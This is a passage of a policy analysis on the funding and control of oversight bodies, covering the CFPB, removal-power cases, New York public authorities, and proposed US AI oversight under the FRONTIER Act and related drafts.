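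In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it, and that the bureau's founding law did both. He also cited early Congresses, which had let the Post Office and customs officials pay their costs from the money they collected.

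Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought these precedents were too different from the bureau's case. A post office that overcharges loses customers, but the bureau could draw up to its cap every year no matter what anyone thought of its work. This is a fair criticism of the design but less convincing as a reading of the Constitution, because Congress had chosen the design and could change it whenever it had the votes.

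Fourteen months later, in July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Fed's 2009 expenses. This reduced the limit for fiscal 2025 from $823 million to $446 million. The formula had once protected the bureau's funding, but it now keeps the lower cap in place until Congress passes another law, so the bureau's opponents don't have to win a new budget fight every year.

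### How the president's appointee stopped the transfers

The law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). The bureau kept its independent income, but only the director could request it, and the president could now dismiss the director at will.

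In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requested no funding for one quarter and spent the bureau's savings instead. In February 2025 President Trump fired the director, Rohit Chopra, and later chose Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, as acting director. Chopra had already drawn $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Vought called the bureau's reserves "excessive" and requested no more funding that year.

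The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of the staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, an order that protects the bureau while the case continues.

As the savings ran out, the government argued that it could not legally ask for more. The law requires the Fed to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings". As Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* explains, the Justice Department decided in November 2025 that earnings meant profits, and the Fed had none. If the Fed takes in $150 billion and spends $160 billion, it has earned $150 billion if "earnings" means revenue, but nothing if it means profits. Ace Cash Express, a payday lender, had made a similar argument when the bureau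 sued it. The bureau dropped that case in April 2025.

Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December 2025, calling it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau and noting that it would achieve what her injunction was meant to prevent, Fortune (2025) reported. A federal judge in California later also ruled the refusal unlawful, according to Banking Dive. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends the government's reading, partly because it would avoid a new dispute about the Appropriations Clause. The word "earnings" could support either reading, but the bureau had drawn money throughout the Fed's earlier losses, and the government adopted the narrower meaning only when it wanted the money to stop.

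Vought then asked for money under protest. He requested $145 million in January 2026 and $75.8 million in the spring, a little under three-quarters of the $104.2 million the bureau had received for the same quarter two years earlier, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). In July, Vought's *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026) asked for $51.7 million to comply with the injunction and added that the bureau could do its work with "a significantly smaller budget". The Fed paid three days later. The three requests totalled $272.5 million for the fiscal year, about 58 per cent of the reduced cap.

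The lower cap also became an argument for cutting staff. In March 2026 the government proposed cutting the bureau from 1,174 employees to 556, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). The government said in its court filing that the bureau's leaders no longer planned to close it. Democratic senators pointed out that the bureau had spent $108 million in a quarter with 1,234 employees (Alsobrooks, Warren and colleagues, 2026). That is $432 million a year, less than the cap of about $467 million. In July the bureau's finance chief told Jackson that it could afford its current staff indefinitely, Banking Dive reported.

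An appeals court refused in June to let the layoffs proceed immediately. Jackson then paused her review of the plan until 3 January 2027 or 60 days after the Senate confirmed a new director, whichever came first, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026). But the bureau had already lost a third of the 1,758 employees it had in fiscal 2024 and had brought in few new penalties.

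Independent income gave the bureau little protection from the executive. It removed Congress's yearly chance to insist on a budget and left the budget to one official whom the president could replace. An ordinary appropriation might have protected the bureau better in 2025, because a 1974 law restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. But it might not have helped much, since the same administration withheld appropriated money elsewhere. The union's lawsuit did more than the funding formula to keep the bureau open.

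### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

Removal protection is supposed to prevent this kind of takeover. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court let a president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent and described a broad presidential power to remove executive officials. It allowed an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court upheld this limit because it considered the commission's work closer to judging and legislating than to executing the law.

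Congress used similar wording for dozens of commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Supreme Court later narrowed the exception. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now be considered at least partly executive, and in *Seila Law* it refused to extend the 1935 ruling to an agency with a single director.

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same removal provision at the same commission.

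The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in the government's name, and Roberts considered all three functions executive. His opinion overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. His main practical argument was that voters who dislike how officials use their power should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

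In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor stressed that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887. She also predicted chaos over which other officials had lost their protection (summarised in Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

The dissenters and Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck down the removal clause and left the rest of the law in force. An agency can therefore lose its independence but keep powers that Congress would have trusted only to an independent agency. Congress could take those powers back, but the president could veto the bill.

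The ruling leaves some room for independence. Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. A body that tests AI models and publishes its findings, but cannot order a company to do anything, might still have protected members. Congress can also require a minimum number of members to be present, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts. Such rules make it harder for a president to use an agency, but they don't stop a president from paralysing it by firing members and leaving their seats empty.

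### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court decided whether Lisa Cook could stay on the Fed's Board of Governors. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, a housing finance regulator accused Cook of having committed mortgage fraud before she took office, and President Trump announced that he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a governor before.

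In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that the law entitled her to see the evidence and answer it before the president decided. He also rejected the government's argument that courts could not review the president's reasons. A valid cause has to be substantial, and it can't be an excuse for finding a "more congenial" governor. But the Court did not fully define cause or decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or serious enough to justify removing her.

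The majority also upheld the Fed's removal protection. It cited the precedent of the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, whose directors answered mostly or entirely to private shareholders. Congress had designed both banks to keep politicians from manipulating money, and Roberts thought the Fed continued that tradition. The government had not challenged the protection in this case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected to settling the matter in a few paragraphs and saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

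Her objection is strong. The modern Fed also writes binding rules for banks and penalises those that break them, and the FTC lost its protection for doing that kind of work. The exception makes more sense as a judgement about the danger of political control over interest rates than as a consistent rule about executive power. The exception offers little to a new regulator, because no agency founded in the 1780s or 1790s did anything like testing AI models.

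### The evidence from central banks

Economists also defend the Fed's independence by arguing that a central bank is better able to convince people it will keep inflation low if politicians cannot direct it. A government facing an election gains from low interest rates, which create jobs quickly and raise prices later. Once workers and companies expect this, workers demand higher wages and companies raise prices right away, so the country gets the inflation without lasting extra jobs.

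Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared central bank independence with economic performance in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent a year. New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

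The pattern does not prove that the laws caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that financial industries dislike inflation, so countries where they are strong both protect their central banks and support high interest rates when necessary. Legal independence also predicts little about inflation where officials ignore the law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared up to 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). In developing countries, they found no link between inflation and central banks' legal independence, but inflation was higher where governments often replaced central bank governors.

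Pressure can work in rich countries too. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed Fed chairman Arthur Burns to keep interest rates low, although he could not simply dismiss Burns as a governor. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel combined this episode with records of presidents' meetings with Fed officials since 1933 and estimated that such pressure raised prices for years without increasing output.

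These studies make a good case for protecting interest-rate decisions. Their lessons are harder to apply to other regulators, because anyone can check a central bank's inflation target against figures published every month. The Fed also supervises banks, and it had the same secure income and protected governors when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Fed's review the following month found that its supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was, and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they did find. Most of their work was confidential, so outsiders could not easily see that they were doing it badly until the bank collapsed. Testing AI models for rare but serious dangers is more like supervising banks than setting interest rates.

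## What later accountability laws changed

New York has passed three main laws to regain control of its public authorities. The 1976 law let legislative leaders block some authorities' projects. The 2005 and 2009 laws relied more on independent board members, published records and a small office that checks whether authorities follow the rules.

### A veto over new projects

The Public Authorities Control Board was created in 1976, after the Urban Development Corporation defaulted. Its founding law, which FindLaw reproduces, requires 14 state corporations, including the Urban Development Corporation and the Housing Finance Agency, to get the board's approval before they borrow or sign contracts for a project. The law leaves Triborough and the MTA off this list, although a separate board reviews the MTA's plans for trains and buses.

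The governor appoints all five members, four of them recommended by party leaders in the legislature. Under the membership section, also on FindLaw, only three can vote: the governor's own choice and the nominees of the Assembly's speaker and the Senate's majority leader. These three must agree unanimously, so any one of them can stop a project.

They used this power in 2005 against a $2.2 billion stadium on Manhattan's West Side, the centrepiece of New York City's bid for the 2012 Olympics. Governor George Pataki wanted it. The speaker, Sheldon Silver, worried that its public cost, estimated at $600 million, could grow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Delay of Olympic Proportions*. On 6 June the representatives of Silver and the Senate leader, Joseph Bruno, abstained. *No New Stadium For New York* (Meyer, 2005) quotes a newspaper report that the abstentions were "tantamount to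 a no vote".

The law directs the board to ask whether a project has enough funding. But in *Remarks by Speaker Sheldon Silver* (Silver, 2005), the speaker objected mainly that new offices planned for the West Side would compete with Lower Manhattan, which he represented and which was still recovering from the attacks of 11 September 2001. This was a reasonable concern for an elected politician, but the veto let one legislator decide for the whole state without a vote in either chamber.

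In 2019 a budget law narrowed the veto. Members may now consider "solely" whether a project has enough committed funds, and the governor can immediately remove a member who exceeds this limit or threatens to. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support for S2459 Comrie* (2025) criticizes Governor Andrew Cuomo for pushing the change through without public debate. The legislature voted to repeal the change in 2022, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the repeal, according to Reinvent Albany's *At End of 2022, Gov Signs Two Accountability Bills, Vetoes Another* (2023). The 2019 rule was still in force at the start of 2026.

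If the speaker's nominee doubts a forecast that a new convention centre will earn $40 million a year, the nominee may vote no, because the doubt is about funding. But the governor, who may be the project's main supporter, decides whether the doubt is genuine or an excuse to oppose the project.

The board's 2022 vote on the Penn Station redevelopment shows how weak its financial review can be. The Urban Development Corporation, now called Empire State Development, asked the board to approve an agreement on payments in place of property taxes. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, urged the board to take more time because the application had no specific financing plan, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Public Authorities by the Numbers* (2022). The board approved it anyway. Reinvent Albany's *PACB Vote Approving Penn Redevelopment Plan Completely Abnormal* (2022)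 found that the item gave its amount as "$N/A", and that the board had voted on only one other such item, for a $4.5 million project. Without knowing what the Penn Station project would cost, members could hardly judge whether there was enough money for it.

Counting only the plans the board refused would understate its influence, because an authority that expects a veto can shrink or drop its plan beforehand. The stadium vote is still the best evidence that the 1976 law gave legislators real power.

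### Independent members and a duty to the mission

New York's *Public Authorities Accountability Act of 2005* grew out of a commission led by the corporate governance expert Ira Millstein. Almost all of the commission's first recommendations went into the law, according to the New York State Archives. The law requires most appointed board members to be independent. Members do not count as independent if, for example, in the past two years they have run the authority, lobbied it for a client or worked for a company that it paid more than $15,000.

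Board members must take state-approved training and set up a committee to oversee the yearly audit. Authorities must send their budgets to the governor and the legislature's finance committees, or to local officials, before the financial year begins. They also had to post their current budgets online, but only "to the extent practicable".

The 2005 law also barred board members from serving as an authority's chief executive, which would have stopped anyone from holding both posts as Moses did at Triborough. Legislators repealed the ban four years later and kept only a rule that a chair who is also chief executive can't help set the chief executive's pay.

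The 2009 law began with an admission that the earlier one had not solved the "fundamental problems". In *The Public Authorities Reform Act of 2009*, its Assembly sponsor, Richard Brodsky (2009), promised that it "fundamentally transforms public authority operations and oversight". The text, which the New York State Senate publishes, removed the words "to the extent practicable" and required authorities to prepare four-year financial plans, write mission statements, choose measures of success and publish yearly self-evaluations.

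Board members now have a legal duty to the authority, its mission and the public. They may consider what a governor or mayor wants, but they must decide for themselves. This makes boards more independent of elected officials, but the law also requires them to explain more to the public.

This duty is difficult to enforce. Suppose a governor presses a housing authority to pay $5 million too much for a donor's land, and the board agrees. The members have probably breached their duty, which is a ground for dismissal. But only whoever appointed a member can dismiss them, and the governor is unlikely to punish members for giving in to his own pressure. The rule does give a reluctant member a good reason to refuse.

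### Review of large contracts

The 2009 law gave the comptroller a veto too. He can require a state authority to submit a contract worth more than $1 million for his approval if the authority awarded it without competition or will use state appropriations to pay for it. The contract then takes effect when he approves it, or after 90 days if he does nothing (30 days for the MTA). By comparison, most state agencies need his approval for any contract over $50,000.

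Governors found it easy to suspend this review. In June 2017 Cuomo declared an emergency over subway breakdowns and suspended 13 legal provisions, including the comptroller's review, for contracts to fix the problem. He extended the order 49 times, and it expired in June 2021. The damage may have been small, since the MTA reported only about a dozen purchases under the order, including leases of restroom trailers. But the Office of the New York State Comptroller found the order's use "difficult to track in any meaningful way".

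Authorities reported spending $3.3 billion in their latest financial years on contracts awarded without competition, but nobody verifies these filings. They gave a total value of zero for 276 active contracts, although they spent $534 million on them that year. Empire State Development accounted for most of that money.

### The Authorities Budget Office

The 2005 law created a unit inside the governor's budget division to monitor authorities, and the 2009 law turned it into the independent Authorities Budget Office. The governor appoints its director for four years and can dismiss them only for stated causes. The office can investigate complaints, issue subpoenas and publicly censure an authority. If an authority withholds records, the office can ask a court to order their release, which avoids a criminal trial like Tobin's.

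The legislature has given the office much less money than its supporters wanted. Its budget was $3.83 million in the 2026 financial year. Reinvent Albany and five other groups asked for $5.13 million for the following year, but the approved budget was $4.08 million, according to Reinvent Albany (2026). That is less than $7,000 for each authority the office oversees. It has 17 employees, each covering about 35 authorities, although the original plan was for 30 full-time employees.

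The office's 2025 annual report named 156 authorities that had not met the state's reporting and disclosure rules, about a quarter of those it covers. The office also checked the websites of 51 authorities between 2021 and 2024. Of the industrial development agencies it reviewed, which give tax breaks to businesses, 83 per cent had not published important documents about sales tax exemptions.

A study of board meetings is more revealing. The office read 397 sets of minutes from 16 authorities, covering January 2023 to June 2025. Boards had closed part of the meeting to the public in 82 per cent of them. Norkin, the office's director, gave legislators this breakdown of the 549 reasons the boards recorded:

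| Reason for closing the meeting | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and properly described | 240 | 44% |
| Probably permitted, but too vague | 155 | 28% |
| Not permitted, such as "marketing strategies" | 145 | 26% |
| Exempt or not stated | 9 | 2% |

The office could do this study only because the authorities had posted their minutes. Disclosure therefore made violations easier to find, but it was much less effective at stopping them.

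The office can use its strongest penalty only when a local authority's report is three years overdue. It can then suspend board members or the chief executive who knowingly failed to file the report, but for no more than 90 days, according to the New York State Senate. The board can vote in public to reinstate a suspended chief executive, as FindLaw's *Power to suspend local authority board members and executive staff* explains. Norkin announced only in February 2026 that the office was warning authorities three years behind on their reports that they faced censure and could eventually lose their board members.

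This power does not cover state authorities, some of which were also far behind on their reports. As of July 2022, the Nassau Health Care Corporation, a public hospital system that spent $611 million in 2016, had not certified a report for any later year.

### Whether authorities behaved differently

No study has compared authorities' decisions before and after these laws closely enough to show what the laws achieved. Smith (2009) answered the question in his title, *Are New York State's Public Authorities Performing Well?*, with "Who Knows?" The self-evaluations under the 2009 law only partly fill this gap, because each authority proposes its own measures. For example, a bridge authority may do well every year on how quickly it repaints its bridges without ever examining whether its tolls are too high.

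The laws didn't make authorities less attractive to governments that want to borrow. Authorities' debt was $329 billion in 2022, up 23 per cent from the figure in the comptroller's 2017 report. Legislators allowed much of this borrowing, and in the 2022-23 budget alone they raised the limits on borrowing for state purposes by $21.7 billion. The governor's proposed capital plan for the 2027 to 2031 financial years relies on authority bonds for $53.3 billion of its $106.1 billion, according to CNHI's *dinapoli release report on proposed executive budget*. Some of this debt may have paid for excellent projects, so the total doesn't measure waste.

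Officials also created many new authorities. *20 Years Later* (Norkin, 2026) attributes most of the growth to local development corporations, non-profit bodies that local governments increasingly use to issue tax-exempt debt. The debt of the older industrial development agencies fell by $1.9 billion between 2020 and 2024, while the new corporations' borrowing on behalf of others rose by $1 billion. The Budget Office must oversee these corporations too, but it cannot stop local governments from setting up more.

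### Why the Port Authority was harder to reform

None of this applied to the Port Authority, because the 2005 law's definition of a state authority leaves out bodies that New York shares with another state, and the 2009 law kept that definition. New York could not have solved the problem alone, because either governor or any of the two states' four legislative chambers can block a change to the Port Authority's rules. For decades the authority was also outside both states' open-records laws. It had its own disclosure policy, but the board could change it.

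On 9 September 2013 the authority closed two of the three lanes reserved for drivers from Fort Lee, New Jersey, at the George Washington Bridge. Traffic jammed the town's streets for four days, trapping school buses and slowing an ambulance. Bridget Anne Kelly, deputy chief of staff to Governor Chris Christie, wanted to punish Fort Lee's mayor for refusing to endorse Christie's re-election. She planned the closures with William Baroni and David Wildstein, two of Christie's political allies at the authority, and the three invented a traffic study to justify the closures. Patrick Foye, the executive director chosen by New York's governor, reopened the lanes on the fifth morning.

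Wildstein pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Kelly and Baroni of fraud. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed their convictions. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the evidence showed "deception, corruption, abuse of power", but that the federal fraud laws apply only to schemes to obtain money or property. Reassigning the lanes was a use of regulatory power, and the extra wages for toll collectors were only a side effect.

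The authority's founders had feared this kind of abuse and wanted to keep party politics out. People close to the governor arranged the closures, so more control by his office would not have prevented them. Rules against political interference in daily operations might have helped, and a requirement to notify towns before closing lanes would have. Having two governors did help, because Foye did not owe his job to Christie.

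A New Jersey legislative committee exposed the plan by subpoenaing Wildstein's emails. An open-records request to the authority might have missed them, because he and Kelly had used private accounts. Both legislatures unanimously passed a broad reform of the authority in 2014, but both governors vetoed it. By 2015 the states had agreed on a narrower change that placed the authority under open-records laws. This gave the public a legal right to the authority's files that the board could not withdraw, but did little to limit the governors' influence over senior appointments.

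### Vetoes, disclosure and penalties

| Remedy | What gives it force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control Board approval | Any voting member can refuse | The governor can remove members |
| Comptroller's contract review | A contract he calls in is invalid without approval | Governors can suspend it in an emergency |
| Independent members with a duty to the mission | Possible dismissal | The official who appointed them decides |
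| Published budgets and reports | Public criticism | Nobody checks most of the figures |
| Budget Office | Subpoenas, censure and suspensions | Few staff and slow penalties |
| Port Authority open-records laws | A legal right to files | Private messages may escape |

The two vetoes worked best because an authority could not legally go ahead without approval. Governors also tried hardest to weaken these vetoes, which suggests that they mattered. Disclosure helped when someone had the time and skill to use it, as in the study of board minutes. But an authority that ignored the rules usually faced no more than a warning.

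A 2023 bill proposed stronger penalties. According to Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support for S6746 Ryan A8121 Thiele* (2023), it would have required authorities to answer the Budget Office's recommendations within 30 days, made it a crime for their top executives to file financial reports they knew to be false, and let the office remove board members who skipped training.

A simpler penalty would be to refuse new borrowing to any authority with overdue reports. The Control Board could enforce this without hiring more investigators. But under the 2019 rule, a member who rejected a well-funded project over late reports would exceed the board's legal powers, and the governor could remove that member at once.

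## How proposed AI and compute oversight bodies are funded and controlled

New York passed its main accountability laws after its authorities had built up large debts. Most AI oversight bodies are still proposals, so legislators can examine their powers before anyone uses them. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had created an AI regulator, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse. But federal agencies already test some models under an executive order, and New York and the European Union have laws that give AI oversight to their own offices.

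### Federal testing without a statute

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark, which tests what AI models can do in a cyberattack, to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* names the agencies that had to set up the benchmark by 1 August, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release.

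The Treasury helps lead both efforts, although it is relatively new to AI. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work. One likely candidate, the AI Transformation Office, mostly coordinates the department's own use of AI.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a frontier developer, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Another developer, OpenAI, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported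 in early November that officials would not disclose how the testing framework works.

The framework has none of the legal protections that Triborough had. Its agencies depend on appropriations, and the president can direct their leaders or revoke the order. It is still hard to oversee because outsiders don't know the requirements a model must meet to pass. Congress could cut the funding, but it would first have to find out which offices are spending it.

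### The June draft and its separate fund

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would write CAISI into law. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director and could normally dismiss the director at will, because the draft has no rule on removal.

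The draft authorises $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The center could also charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licenses, and spend them "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". This would give it independent revenue, much like the consumer bureau's.

The law caps the consumer bureau's income. The center's fees could not exceed its costs, but the center would have a good deal of control over those costs. The draft also doesn't clearly subtract appropriations from the costs that fees may recover. If the center spent $100 million in a year and Congress appropriated the full amount, the draft, read literally, would let the center collect another $100 million in fees and keep it for later years. The drafters probably meant the fees to cover only what Congress had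 not paid for, and a court might read "recover" that way, but one more sentence in the draft would make this clear.

Such savings could not keep the center running indefinitely, because it could not borrow and a sunset clause would end it three years after the law passed. The draft's ban on state laws about AI development would also expire after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Congress would then have to review both parts of the bargain at about the same time.

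Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the center would have two jobs that could conflict. It would have to preserve American leadership in AI and "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI systems. It would also license the auditors who judge whether developers have reduced catastrophic risks enough. If an auditor reported that the leading American model was unsafe while a Chinese rival was about to release a better one, the director would have one legal duty that favours speed and another that favours caution.

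The draft's secrecy rule is stricter than the center's work seems to require. Information that companies give the center would be exempt from disclosure laws, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. No government could use it "to regulate an activity" of the company it concerns. Under the draft, the center must also refer problems that auditors find to the Attorney General. A developer could argue that the secrecy rule makes those referrals useless as evidence, at least if they rely on documents the developer supplied.

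The draft addresses the shortage of expertise that weakened earlier overseers. It would let the Secretary pay scientists and engineers as much as the vice president earns, which is well above the normal federal scale but far less than top AI researchers can earn at a frontier developer.

On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a narrower bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In a text from the House Science Committee (2026), the Secretary again appoints the director but must choose someone with enough experience for the job.

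### An office without a budget

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier-safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with two more members from each party, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

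The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The strictest rules would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

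A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The Secretary would appoint this official without the Senate's approval. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. It suggests the difference is a drafting accident, because the job replaced that of the CAISI director in the June draft. Either way, senators would lose the chance to ask a nominee in public how strictly he or she would apply the law.

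The new bill drops most of the funding in the June draft. It authorises no appropriation and allows fees only for the cost of registering developers. If registration cost $1 million a year, and licensing auditors and reading their reports cost $40 million, developers would pay the $1 million and the other $40 million would need a separate appropriation. The office might not be able to spend even the fees, because federal agencies normally have to pass fees to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep the money.

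Congress would therefore keep tight control over the office's budget, but the office could easily end up like New York's Authorities Budget Office, with broad duties and a tiny staff. The Under Secretary could raise the law's thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half as many calculations, the company could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

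A weak federal office would matter more because the bill restricts the states. They could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The ban has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft. If Congress lost interest, it could leave the office without staff while states remained unable to impose new requirements of their own in these areas. The word "new" also leaves some doubt about whether states could keep enforcing existing laws.

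The bill partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general enforce most of the federal rules by suing developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A state could act when the federal administration preferred not to. This is a real check on the executive, though states would still depend on the federal office to write good rules and license competent auditors.

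### Auditors whom developers pay

The bill leaves most of the detailed inspection to private organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation distinguishes two levels of review. An ordinary auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. For the very largest developers, a federally licensed organisation also judges whether the framework is good enough.

The licensed organisation would have a right to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, which is much better access than Celler's committee had at the Port Authority. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw them. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do about any problems, and the organisation would then have a week to give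 its opinion of the plan.

However, the developer would choose its auditor and presumably pay it. The bill bars payments that depend on the result of the ordinary audits, but for the licensed organisations it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. This matters because there are few potential clients. An auditor with only two, each paying the same fee, would lose half its income if one left. The rating agencies and underwriters that missed the Supply System's problems also had business reasons not to look too closely.

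The Under Secretary would have some ways to counter this pressure. They could order a second assessment, and they would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored the auditor's warning about the problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the industry.

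Lawsuits would do little to make auditors careful. The bill protects a licensed auditor from all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct with unusually strong evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but this protection is so broad that a careless auditor would risk only its licence and reputation.

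The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. It makes this point in a critique of a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI had enough staff for six evaluations a year and developers released ten models, four could reach the public without a finished test. Cutting CAISI's budget would therefore weaken the rule without a vote to repeal it. By contrast, a company cannot sell a drug just because the FDA missed its review deadline.

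### Emergency orders that expire

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them.

If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so the Secretary must issue a final order by 15 April or let the model return. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time.

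These limits address the problem, seen at Triborough, of a power continuing simply because nobody ends it. The Secretary would have to justify every extension. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court, but courts could hear only constitutional objections to a provisional order.

Under the bill, four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days, so no single committee would have the monopoly that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. The public would see only final orders, with sensitive parts removed, and might never learn of a provisional one.

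The reporting rules are weaker when the Secretary decides not to act. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but nothing requires the Secretary to respond or to tell Congress about the warning. The auditor's next regular report should describe the problem, but the developer could redact much of it before publication. The Atomic Energy Commission's worst failures also involved warnings that it received and kept quiet. Requiring the Secretary to send the four committees a short notice whenever the Secretary rejects a warning would close this gap.

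In its *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan stresses that this would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The rule might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models, depending on the reasons the department gave.

### Plans for a stronger regulator

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a commission like the ones that regulate nuclear power and energy. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna also plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

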